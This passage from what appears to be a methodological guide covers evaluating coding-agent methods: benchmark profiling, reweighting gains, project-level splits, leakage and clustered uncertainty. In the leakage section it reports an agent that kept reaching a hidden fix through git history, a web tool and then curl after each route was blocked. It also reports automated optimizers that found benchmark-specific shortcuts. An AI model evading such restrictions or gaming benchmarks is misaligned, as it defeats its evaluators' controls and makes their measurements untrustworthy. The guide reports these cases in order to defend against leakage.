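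Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of issues to fix. Only FeatBench and SWE-Gym Lite fell into the same group on novelty, even though the first is labelled as features and the second as fixes. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small difference, so the benchmarks can still overlap a good deal. Even so, the result shows that a shared label is a poor reason to treat two benchmarks as interchangeable.

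Some of this comes from how each benchmark was built. FeatBench includes only changes that modify existing functions, without adding or deleting any. FeatureBench deletes working code and has the agent restore it, so nearly all its gold patches are pure additions. Its high novelty scores result from that procedure and aren't evidence that the agent has to invent much.

The profile is also modestly associated with success. In all six configurations, resolved runs were concentrated among tasks with low spread and low centrality. The associations ranged from 0.14 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. Entropy had the strongest association in every configuration, yet the combined spread axis leaves it out.

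The study covers only Python tasks. The projects, the hints given to the agent and the construction rules vary together across the benchmarks, so the profile shows how the benchmarks differ but not why. Profiling also requires a finished patch, so a team can profile completed work but not upcoming requests.

A gold patch is only one possible solution. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (2025) looked at 29 tasks in Verified where the developers had edited several files and at least one leading agent had succeeded. In 20 of them, an agent had passed the tests by editing a single file. Some of these single-file patches may be neat alternatives, and others may be incomplete fixes that the tests missed.

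### Profiling the target work

To use the profile, the team needs a set of finished changes from the work its claim is about. The call-graph team could draw a few hundred merged fixes from the period named in its claim, across the projects in its sampling frame, and then compute the same indicators for those fixes and for the benchmark.

Shayanfar and colleagues recommend that the team keep the original request, starting commit and accepted patch for each change, and record what the developer knew at the start. They advise counting changes with missing requests or tests and marking them as incomplete, because dropping them without saying so can make the evaluation easier than the real work. They also recommend scaling the benchmark tasks and the real work the same way, since rescaling each separately can hide differences between them.

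Computing a profile doesn't involve running tests, so the team can include changes that could never become benchmark tasks. Such changes may be common. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 242 tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and 57.9% of the original changes had touched no test file.

Merged work is itself a filtered record, as Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out. Abandoned attempts leave no merge behind, and neither do many incidents. Recorded agent sessions avoid part of this problem but bring filters of their own, as two collections show:

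- The tasks from Lu and colleagues change a median of 8 files and 411 lines. They had discarded every change under 100 lines, so this can't be the typical size of a change.
- Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe 132 tasks from developers at Meta with a median of 2 files and 39 lines. They kept only conversations in which the developer sent a single prompt, which probably favours small jobs.

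The mean size of a change in the Meta collection is 697.8 lines, because one change has 77,879. Comparing averages would be useless here, so the team should compare whole distributions, or at least the share of tasks in each size band.

The type of request matters too. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, classified about 14,000 messages developers sent to the coding agent in JetBrains editors. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%, whereas together they make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The other messages included planning, review, refactoring and questions about the code. The same classifier found a visibly different mix in each of three public collections of agent sessions. The researchers conclude that no benchmark is realistic in general, and that benchmark makers should name the use they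 have in mind and measure it.

For the call-graph team, the wording of requests matters at least as much as their type, because the step needs a function name to start from. The first message in a JetBrains session averages about 31 words, which leaves little room for a traceback. The team should therefore add to the profile the share of requests that name at least one function in the codebase. If that share is 80% in the benchmark and 30% in the target work, the step will often lack a starting function there.

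### Which tasks are hard for agents

The team can't compare tasks on every property, so it helps to know which ones have mattered before. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) covers 45,769 tasks from 1,553 projects, mostly in Python. One model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task about five times in the OpenHands scaffold. Al-Haque and Johnson described each task by 54 features of the gold patch, the codebase and the wording of the request, then trained a classifier to predict whether any attempt would succeed.

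The classifier's AUC on held-out tasks was 0.863. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Request wording only | 0.599 |
| Codebase only | 0.839 |
| Gold patch only | 0.846 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The three strongest predictors of failure were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate edited blocks, and the distance between those blocks. The wording of the request seemed to matter mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. A feature of the request was among the five largest influences on the prediction for 70% of those tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks.

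The AUC in the codebase result would probably be lower if it were measured on held-out projects. The researchers split their data by task, with about 29 tasks per project on average, so most projects probably had tasks in both the training and the held-out portions. Features such as the number of files are nearly constant within a project, so they can identify it. The classifier may partly have learned that tasks from a particular project usually fail, which doesn't help with a project it has never seen.

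The study also covers only one model in one scaffold, although task difficulty seems to carry over between scaffolds to some extent. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), solve rates on 7,102 tasks attempted with Qwen3.5 correlated at 0.67 between two scaffolds. *DARE* (2026) defines a task's difficulty more broadly, as its failure rate across several agents, and predicts it from 151 features.

A feature that predicts difficulty doesn't necessarily predict where a method helps. In the data that Al-Haque and Johnson used, the model solved 49.8% of tasks on every attempt and 32.5% on none. A new method can't raise the solve rate on the first group, only lower it, and it may not help on the second if the agent was failing for reasons unrelated to finding the code. The difficulty studies are a good source of candidate properties, but the team still has to measure the gain separately for each kind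 of task.

### Reweighting the gain to the target mix

Suppose the team has done this for single-file and multi-file changes. To keep the numbers round, this example uses a split of 400 to 100 for Verified instead of the actual 429 to 71.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved without the step | Solved with it | Gain | Share of benchmark | Share of target work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-file | 400 | 180 | 208 | 7 points | 80% | 30% |
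| Multi-file | 100 | 20 | 22 | 2 points | 20% | 70% |

The overall gain on the benchmark is the average of the two gains, weighted by the benchmark's mix:

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0 points

If 70% of the target work consists of multi-file changes, the team keeps the two gains and swaps in the new weights:

0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.5 points

So a step that added 6 points on the benchmark would add about 3.5 on the target work, even though its effect on each kind of task had not changed.

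A team that knows its target mix only roughly can calculate the gain for a range of mixes. In this example, the gain falls by one point for every 20 percentage points of multi-file work, from 7 points with none to 2 points when all the work is multi-file. Cheung, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this approach in epidemiology in *From Subgroups to Population Composition*. In their survey data, drought added about 14 cases of stunted growth per 1,000 children. They estimated it would add about 33 per 1,000 in a population where no mother had any education.

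Reweighting doesn't always change much. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, under three different subject mixes. The best model's score ranged from 77.6% to 79.7%, but its lead over the second-best stayed between 9.8 and 10.7 points. If the call-graph step gained 6 points on both kinds of task, the mix wouldn't affect the overall gain.

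The reweighted gain is also less certain than the original one, because 70% of its weight is on the multi-file gain, which comes from a net two tasks out of 100. One more solved multi-file task would have raised the reweighted gain from 3.5 to 4.2 points.

### When the reweighted gain is wrong

The calculation assumes that the gain on each kind of task is the same in the target work as in the benchmark, and that only the proportions change. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) relies on the same assumption to estimate how a model will score on the mix of inputs it receives in use. Cheung and colleagues explain that the assumption requires every kind of case in the target to appear in the study, and any unmeasured property that changes the effect to be the same in both.

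The first condition can fail even when the labels match. Of the 71 multi-file tasks in Verified, 49 edit two files and only two edit more than five. If the target's multi-file work looks like the sessions collected by Lu and colleagues, with a median of eight files, the benchmark has almost no comparable tasks, and reweighting cannot make up for the gap.

Larger changes seem to be a different kind of task. In *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), models given automatically retrieved files resolved 12.7% to 15.5% of single-file tasks, 2.2% to 4.5% of those with two or three files, and none with eleven or more. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026) reports a similar drop for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 17.7% on tasks with one or two files to 4.0% on those with five or more. These scores are low by late-2026 standards, and a stronger model's success rate might not drop sharply until tasks involve more files. The team could split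 multi-file tasks into narrower bands, but each band would then contain very few tasks.

Hidden properties are harder to deal with. Suppose the target's single-file tasks come mostly from web applications that look up their handlers at runtime, so the call graph is useless and the gain is zero. The true figure would then be 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, and the team could not have seen this from the split between single-file and multi-file tasks.

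The step raised the share of single-file tasks solved from 45% to 52%, which can be described as a gain of 7 points or an increase of about 16%. These descriptions lead to different predictions for harder projects where the model solves only half as many tasks to begin with. If the gain in points carries over, the reweighted gain is still 3.5 points. If the ratio carries over, both gains halve and the result is 1.75 points. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population* (2022) proves that the two assumptions are largely incompatible unless the treatment has no average effect or one makes still stronger assumptions. The team should say which assumption it is using, or report both results.

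The direct check is to run a few dozen tasks of each kind from the target work, with and without the step. A sample that small can't measure the gain precisely, but it can reveal a large error, such as when the step gains 7 points on the benchmark's single-file tasks but loses 10 on the target's. The team needs to do this anyway, because the 7-point and 2-point figures both come from tasks on which it tuned the step.

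## Keeping development projects and test projects apart

To learn what its step does on new projects, the call-graph team needs projects that influenced none of its choices. Keeping them that way takes some care, because information about a test task can reach the method by several routes.

### Routes of leakage

The table starts with the most direct route and ends with the one furthest from the team's control.

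| Route | Example | How to block it |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | The team tunes the step on a task, then counts that task in the final score | Score only tasks that nobody used during development |
| Another task from the same file or project | A rule that the team wrote for one Django bug also helps with other Django bugs | Put all of a project's tasks on the same side |
| Copied code and forks | A test project contains a copy of a development project's code | Search for near-duplicates, and treat forks as one project |
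| Later commits and web pages | The model finds the developers' fix in the project's history or on GitHub | Delete later history, cut off the network and read the transcripts |
| Test results | The team looks at the test score, changes the step and tests again | Freeze the method, then test once |
| The model's training data | The model's developer trained it on the issue and its fix | Use tasks that are newer than the model |

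Django provides an example of leakage within a project. Its database fields attach themselves to a class through a method called `contribute_to_class`, and a simple call graph can't show which field's version of the method will run. If the team noticed this on one task and added a rule for it, the rule would help with Django tasks that nobody on the team had ever opened, but not with tasks from a compiler project.

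A test project can contain code copied from a development project. The Python installer pip, for example, ships with its own copy of requests, which is one of the twelve projects in SWE-bench. If a method was developed on SWE-bench, testing it on pip would therefore include some development code. Searching for identical files misses many copies, so *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) compares the names and literal values in each pair of files instead. It counts two files as duplicates if they share at least 80% of their combined distinct items, and at least 70% when repeated items are counted separately.

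Later commits are hard to hide from an agent that can run commands. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, 2026), a talk about the cloud company Nebius's leaderboard of fresh tasks, describes three attempts. The Nebius team first set each project to the commit before the fix, but Claude Code found the fix with `git log --all`. After the team deleted the later history, the agent used its web tool to fetch the discussion of the fix from GitHub. When the team restricted that tool, the agent downloaded the discussion with `curl`. Cutting off the network altogether is therefore safer than disabling tools one by one.

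### Four ways to split the tasks

A split is the rule that decides which tasks the team may develop on and which it saves for testing.

| Split | Claim it supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By task, at random | New tasks in the same projects, with no regard to when the code was written | Almost nothing, but it leaves most routes open |
| By file or class | Work on new files in a codebase the method already knows | Tasks that edit several files tie those files together, which leaves fewer ways to divide them |
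| By project | Projects the method has never met | Each test project needs its own installation, and the result is less precise because there are fewer projects than tasks |
| By date | Future work in the same projects | The team must wait for new tasks or give up recent ones during development |

The call-graph team wants to make a claim about new Python projects, so it should split its tasks by project. Splitting by date as well, so that the test tasks are newer than the model, keeps them from leaking into the model's training data.

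In *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, LeClair and McMillan (2019) measured how much the split matters for older models that write short descriptions of functions, a task called code summarisation. They used 2.1 million Java functions from over 28,000 projects, made four random splits by function and four by project, and trained the same kind of model on each. The average BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the developer's description on a scale of 0 to 100, was 23.02 with the function splits and 17.41 with the project splits. The worst function split still scored higher than the best project split, so an unlucky draw can't explain the difference.

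Changing how training data is chosen can reverse the ranking of methods, which is a bigger problem than lowering every method's score equally. In *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed this by training models on equally large sets of Java functions, chosen in different ways, and scoring them on the same test functions. The table gives the F1 scores for predicting a function's name from its code. F1 combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model predicted.

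| Training functions | Code2Vec | Code2Seq | Gain from switching to Code2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample from all projects, including the test projects | 57.9 | 46.5 | −11.4 |
| Only from other projects | 16.7 | 33.0 | +16.3 |

Code2Vec picks a name from those in its training data, which works well if that data includes the same project. Code2Seq builds a name word by word, so it does better on an unfamiliar project. A team that split its data at random would have rejected Code2Seq, even though it did better on new projects. Of the 18 earlier papers that Nie and colleagues examined, 15 used random splits.

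Code2Vec also scored higher on the date split, with 53.9 against 40.6 on a different set of test functions. For a company that retrains a model on its own code every few months, the date split is the realistic one, and a project split would understate how useful the model is. *ESALE* (2024), a later summarisation method, reports results on the project-based dataset from Nie and colleagues and on two older datasets with random splits, so readers can compare the results.

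Splitting by project also removes many of the copies, though not all. In one large Java collection, Allamanis found that about 24% of the test files had a near-duplicate in the training set after a random split by file, and 8.9% did after a split by project. Duplicates can inflate scores considerably. On a JavaScript collection, a simple model's accuracy at predicting the names in code fell from 17.7% to 8.6% once he removed the duplicates from the test set. Larger models benefited more from the duplicates, so copied code can also distort comparisons between small and large models.

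Duplicates sometimes belong in a test set. Allamanis gives the example of a tool that recovers readable names in scrambled JavaScript, which often contains copies of well-known libraries. The tool is meant to recognise those libraries, so its test set should include them.

### Moving a trained model to another project

Defect prediction, an older field, directly tests whether predictors work on other projects. A defect predictor learns from a project's records which parts of its code are likely to contain bugs. According to Zimmermann's *Cross-project defect prediction*, predictors trained and tested on the same project could reach about 80% precision (the share of flagged parts that had bugs) and 80% recall (the share of buggy parts that were flagged).

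*Cross-project defect prediction* (2009) tested 622 combinations in which a defect predictor was trained on one project and applied to another. The 12 systems included Firefox, Eclipse and parts of Windows. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) succeeded, meaning that precision, recall and accuracy were all above 75%. Many predictors would have missed that threshold even within their own project, but some of the failures were extreme. A predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, while one trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of those in Firefox. Both are web browsers, and the paper concludes that choosing a training project from the same domain isn't enough.

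Later researchers proposed many ways to make defect predictors transfer between projects. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski replicated 24 of them on five datasets in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, because the original studies had used different data and performance measures. The approach that performed best, proposed in 2009, puts the measurements from different projects on a common scale.

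Vulnerability detection had a similar problem, but the cause is harder to identify. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) took four detectors with published F1 scores of up to 85% and ran them on code from real projects. On average, F1 fell by 73% from the published figures. VulDeePecker's F1 fell from a published 85.4% to 12.2% on code from Chromium and Debian.

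The change of projects can't fully explain the drop in F1. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the detectors on the real code, F1 was still 54% below the published figures, even though the training and test functions now came from the same projects. The original data had been easier in other ways. After VulDeePecker's preprocessing, 67% of its samples were duplicates, and 31% were vulnerable, compared with 9% of the functions in the Chromium and Debian data. F1 tends to be lower when vulnerable code is rare.

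*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) criticises even that dataset for containing only code from commits related to vulnerabilities, whereas a real user would scan an entire project. The paper introduces a new dataset built from complete codebases and tests four detectors on it.

### When to split by file

A company that adapts a model to its own codebase doesn't need a project split, because it doesn't need to show that the model works elsewhere. A random split would still overestimate the model's performance. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026) trained code-completion models at IBM on two private codebases, one with 13 million lines of C and C++ and the other with 1.3 million lines of Java. They wrote 329 test cases by hand with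 the developers.

The scores matched the developers' experience only after the researchers removed from the training data every file that supplied a test case. Files in these codebases were long, and different parts of a file often contained similar code. A model trained on the rest of a file therefore did much better on the test than it would for a developer writing new code. The researchers also searched the training data for each expected answer to make sure it didn't appear in another file.

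This study is about training a model, but the same thing can happen with a prompt or a tool. If the call-graph team wanted to make a claim only about new work in Django, it could tune on some Django files and test on others.

### How a test set becomes a development set

A team can keep its test projects separate from its development tasks and still leak information by checking the test score too often. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of its step, none of which has any real effect. Each version changes the outcome of 60 tasks out of 500, the same number as a step that solves 45 new tasks and loses 15 old ones. But here each change is equally likely to be a win or a loss, so the net gain has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7 tasks.

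If the versions vary independently, the best of 20 will be about 1.87 standard deviations above zero on average:

1.87 × 7.7 ≈ 14 tasks, or 2.9 percentage points

The team would report a gain of nearly 3 points for a step that does nothing, even though nobody cheated. Real versions of a method share most of their code, so their scores would vary less and the effect would probably be smaller, but it is present whenever the team picks the winner by its score on the test set.

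Automated tools can now make this kind of search much longer by letting a model rewrite a scaffold repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the score. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied 21 cases in which such a tool had produced a significant gain on the tasks it searched over. They disabled any shortcuts they could find in the new scaffold and gave the old scaffold as much computation as the new one used. On average, shortcuts specific to the benchmark accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

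The most extreme case was in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent follows instructions such as heating a mug. The tool wrote a 503-line program that included a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. The program solved every task in the search set without calling the language model.

On SWE-bench Verified, a tool called Meta-Harness improved a Qwen model's scaffold in four cases, and Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts in three of them. But in two of those three, the new scaffold did worse than the old one on tasks outside the search. Reading the code for shortcuts therefore doesn't replace running the method on new tasks.

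New tasks from the projects a method was developed on only partly test whether it generalises to other projects. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a tool developed a scaffold on 50 tasks, and the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.2 points across all 500 tasks in Verified. Scores rose on eight of the twelve projects, including Django (10.8 points) and sympy (4.7), and fell on one. *HarnessCompass* argues that a scaffold that had merely memorised 50 tasks couldn't have improved results on so many others. That is a good argument against memorising tasks, but Django was among the projects the tool had worked on, so the result can't rule out fitting to projects.

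### How worried should a team be?

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers collected new test sets for well-known benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. The second result matters more for judging whether a method is an improvement, and it suggests that years of public reuse had done less damage than theory allows.

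The call-graph team has less reason for confidence, because those studies drew their new test sets to resemble the old ones, whereas a new software project can differ from the old ones in ways that break the method. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested how new tasks affected scaffolds that automated tools had tuned for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. One of the tools, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set of tasks, but these transferred poorly when the researchers introduced a second set.

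Detailed feedback also makes overfitting easier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, over a certain range, the test set size needed for safe reuse grows exponentially with the number of separate criteria reported. It also shows that deliberate attacks can exploit this on real benchmarks, but does not establish how often this happens in ordinary development. A team that checks twelve project scores after each change runs a higher risk of overfitting than one that checks a single total.

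### A protocol for testing once

The safest approach is to divide the projects into three groups before tuning starts.

1. **Development projects.** The team can do anything it likes with these, including reading the gold patches and studying every failure. The twelve SWE-bench projects belong here. More can come from the SWE-rebench V2 collection described earlier.
2. **Validation projects.** These should be different projects, perhaps eight or ten, that the team uses only to choose between a few finished versions. It should record every time it looks at the scores.
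3. **Test projects.** Nobody runs the method on these until the team has frozen it. Ideally, somebody outside the team keeps the list, much as Scale AI keeps the held-out part of SWE-bench Pro private.

Freezing the method means fixing everything that could change the result: the code and prompts, the model version and its settings, the scaffold, the token limits, and the list of test tasks. The team should save a dated copy of these and of its planned analysis. It then runs the test projects with and without the step being tested, and reports the result whatever it is. Testing once means running one planned experiment, which can include several runs of each task to average out random variation.

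The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. Badertdinov reports that operational problems invalidate one or two model runs each month on the SWE-rebench leaderboard. If the model provider's server goes down, it is fair to run the task again. If the agent runs out of context, that is usually a failure of the agent, and a second try would give it an advantage. The same rule must apply to runs with and without the step.

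*Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) follows much of this procedure. The researchers chose between candidate scaffolds by validation score alone and looked at the test results only after the search had ended. They also measured "selection regret", the difference between the chosen scaffold's test score and the best test score among the candidates. Some regret is normal, and a team shouldn't try to remove it by switching to the version with the best test score.

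The validation score is too high to report as the result. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), 115 of 162 final scaffolds had a test score below the best validation score from the same search. The paper notes that the two sets may also have differed in difficulty, so selecting on validation scores might not explain the whole gap.

If the method fails the test, the team can study the failures and improve it, but those test projects then become development projects, and the next version needs new ones. Each test project takes time to set up and can provide only one result that development hasn't influenced.

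### Fresh tasks

This drawback is easier to accept when there is a steady supply of new tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automatically collects tasks from GitHub and records when each issue and fix appeared. Its leaderboard marks any result that includes an issue older than the model's release, since the model could have trained on it. By 2026, it was testing about thirty models each month on problems from the month before.

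The first results suggested that gains on SWE-bench Verified may not carry over to newer tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 model scored 39.7% on Verified, against 35.2% for the December 2024 version. On tasks from March and April 2025, the newer version scored 21.3% and the older one 21.9%. Training on Verified's tasks is one possible reason, but so are chance and the different mix of tasks. Both versions' lower scores on the newer tasks are weaker evidence of such training, because the pipeline checks those tasks automatically and lets through some that are unclear or impossible.

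Fresh tasks prevent leakage through training data, and nobody can have tuned a method on them before they existed. But they can still come from projects used in development, such as Django, so the call-graph team has to remove those projects from each month's tasks. Plenty of tasks should remain, since the original benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects. The network also has to stay off, because the fix for last month's issue is already on GitHub.

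New tasks also become less useful for testing once models have been trained on them. Badertdinov says frontier labs have trained models on the first public SWE-rebench dataset, so it is better suited to development than to testing. A team can work in monthly cycles, testing a frozen version of its method on one month's tasks and then using those tasks to develop the next version.

### Signs that the separation failed

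Somebody judging a published gain usually can't watch the team at work, but several things can give leakage away:

- The published version has the best test score of all the versions the team tried. This can happen honestly, but choosing by validation often means giving up the peak. The final scaffold in *MemoHarness* (2026) scored lower on two benchmarks than an earlier version had during the search.
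- The paper compares many settings on the test projects, and the recommended setting is the winner of that comparison.
- The prompt or code contains file names, function names or unexplained numbers that fit the test projects. Ding and colleagues found a rule about patch size that had been fitted to SWE-bench.
- The transcripts show the agent running `git log --all` or requesting pages from GitHub.
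- The code changed after the first test run, or some projects on the original list are missing from the results.
- A crude method that copies the most similar training example does surprisingly well. Allamanis recommends including one as a check for duplicated code.

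## Measuring the gain across projects, with its uncertainty

Once the team has frozen its method and run it on the test tasks, it needs to report the gain and how uncertain it is. The usual formulas treat tasks as independent, which is wrong when hundreds of them come from one codebase. The SWE-bench Verified result, 200 tasks solved without the call-graph step and 230 with it, can illustrate the arithmetic, though a real test would use new projects.

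### Why 500 tasks are not 500 independent observations

Tasks from one project resemble each other because they share coding conventions, a test suite and often the same few modules. If the call-graph step happens to suit Django, it will help on many Django tasks at once. A poll of 500 people has the same problem if 231 of them live in one village whose main employer has just closed. Many of those 231 will give similar answers, so the last hundred interviews there will add little to what the pollster knows about the country.

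The intraclass correlation measures how much outcomes within a project resemble each other, as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between projects. A value of 0 means that knowing the project doesn't help to predict the outcome, and a value of 1 means that all tasks in a project have the same outcome. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with waiting times. One project closes three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another after 20, 40 and 80 hours. Waits differ by up to a factor of four within each project, but the typical waits of the two projects differ by a factor of twenty. On a logarithmic scale, most of the variation therefore lies between the projects, and the intraclass correlation is high.

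Survey researchers use the intraclass correlation to calculate a design effect, which is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. If every project supplies m tasks, the formula is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. When projects differ in size, m becomes the sum of the squared project sizes divided by the total number of tasks. For Verified's twelve projects, that is:

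(231² + 75² + 44² + 34² + 32² + 22² + 22² + 19² + 10² + 8² + 2² + 1²) / 500 = 64,600 / 500 = 129.2

If the intraclass correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 128.2 × 0.05 = 7.4, so the 500 tasks provide about as much information as 67 independent tasks.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 0.012 | 2.5 | 197 |
| 0.034 | 5.4 | 93 |
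| 0.05 | 7.4 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 13.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 129.2 | 3.9 |

The last row gives the effective number of projects. Because Django is so large, the twelve projects carry about as much weight as 3.9 projects of equal size.

These losses apply to claims about new projects. If the team is making a claim only about new tasks from the same twelve projects, in the same proportions, then the set of projects is fixed and the effective sample size is close to 500.

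### How much outcomes depend on the project

An intraclass correlation of 0.05 is a little high for SWE-bench Verified, but realistic. Qiu (2026, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*) calculated the correlation for 129 public submissions to the benchmark. The median was 0.034, and the middle half of submissions fell between 0.024 and 0.049. Much of the correlation came from some projects having harder tasks than others. When Qiu adjusted for the difficulty of each task, the median fell to 0.012.

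Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reached a similar conclusion from 166 public runs. The project explained 7% of the variation in task difficulty. Tasks from scikit-learn were clearly easier than those from astropy, while the other projects differed less clearly.

Other outcomes depend more on the project. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.08 and 0.16 for three measures of how coding-agent sessions unfold. Russo found a much higher 0.39 for the time between an agent opening a pull request and somebody merging or closing it, meaning that about two-fifths of the variation in waiting times was between projects. That estimate uses 25,841 pull requests from 392 public projects and adjusts for the size of the change, the agent, and the project's popularity, language, size and age. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.24 to 0.52, and removing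 one particular project would lower the estimate to 0.31.

This waiting time doesn't measure success, because a maintainer can reject a pull request in two minutes or take a week to merge an excellent one. In Russo's wider dataset, more than half of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, and some may have been merged by the developer who launched the agent. Whether a pull request is rejected is a closer measure of success, and this also varied between projects, with an intraclass correlation of 0.26. That figure is on a different statistical scale from the 0.39, so the two aren't directly comparable. A rejection also doesn't show that the code was wrong. Russo's study is good evidence that projects handle agents' work very differently, but it doesn't estimate how much a method's gain varies between projects.

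### Comparing the same tasks with and without the step

The team should run both versions on the same tasks and compare them task by task. Each task then scores +1 if only the run with the step solved it, −1 if only the run without the step did, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 45 tasks score +1 and 15 score −1. The average is the 6.0-point gain, and the standard deviation of the task scores is:

√(60/500 − 0.06²) = 0.34, or 34 points

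Dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 1.5 points. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3.0 to 9.0 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the interval would run from −0.1 to 12.1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired comparison because it removes the variation from some tasks being easier than others for both versions.

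Pairing also changes which intraclass correlation the team needs. Qiu's figures describe how similar the solved-or-failed outcomes are within a project, but for a gain the team needs to know how similar the paired scores of +1, −1 and 0 are. If scikit-learn's tasks are easy, they are easy with and without the step, so that difference between projects mostly cancels out. But two projects with the same resolved rate can have very different gains, for example if only one of them looks up its functions at runtime.

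The paired scores can have a tiny intraclass correlation even when the gain varies a lot between projects. Suppose the true gain has a standard deviation of 4 points across projects. The scores of individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 34 points, so the intraclass correlation is only 4² / (4² + 34²) = 0.014. The gain could still be 8 points on one project and zero on the next, and this variation would raise the standard error on Verified from 1.5 to 2.5 points.

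### Repeating the runs

The same agent can solve different tasks each time it runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on all of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setting. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. A temperature of 0, which should make a model choose the same words each time, didn't remove the variation.

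In many of these settings, the resolved rate had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, so the difference between two single runs of the same agent would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each version could easily be luck, while a gain of 6 points would be unusual by chance.

Running each version several times reduces this noise. Miller gives an example in which the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs per task reduce the variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and more runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. The team should average the runs for each task before calculating a standard error, because counting 500 tasks run four times as 2,000 observations would make the result look more precise than it is. More runs don't measure how well the step would work on projects the team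 hasn't tested.

### Reporting the gain for each project

The overall gain of 6.0 points could come from anywhere. In this invented breakdown, Django supplies 24 of the 30 extra tasks.

| Project | Tasks | Solved only with the step | Solved only without it | Gain (points) | Overall gain if this project is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 30 | 6 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| sympy | 75 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
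| sphinx | 44 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| matplotlib | 34 | 2 | 1 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6.4 |
| astropy | 22 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6.3 |
| xarray | 22 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| pytest | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| pylint | 10 | 0 | 1 | −10.0 | 6.3 |
| requests | 8 | 1 | 0 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| seaborn | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| flask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The gain is 10.4 points on Django and 2.2 on the other 269 tasks combined. If the tasks within each group were independent, the 95% interval would run from 5.5 to 15.3 points for Django and from −1.3 to 5.8 for the rest. The step may well have some effect outside Django, but the evidence for it is weak.

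The largest and smallest gains in the table, on requests and pylint, each come from a single task, so the counts belong next to the percentages. The average gain is 6.0 points if every task counts equally and 2.3 if every project does. The equal-project average is closer to what the team wants to know about a new project, but here one extra solved task in flask would add 8.3 points to it. For a real test, the team should set a minimum number of tasks per project and choose in advance which average to report.

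### Leaving out one project at a time

The last column of the table shows the gain recalculated twelve times, omitting a different project each time. The gain stays between 5.9 and 6.6 points except when Django is omitted, when it falls to 2.2. A claim about Python projects in general shouldn't depend that much on a single project.

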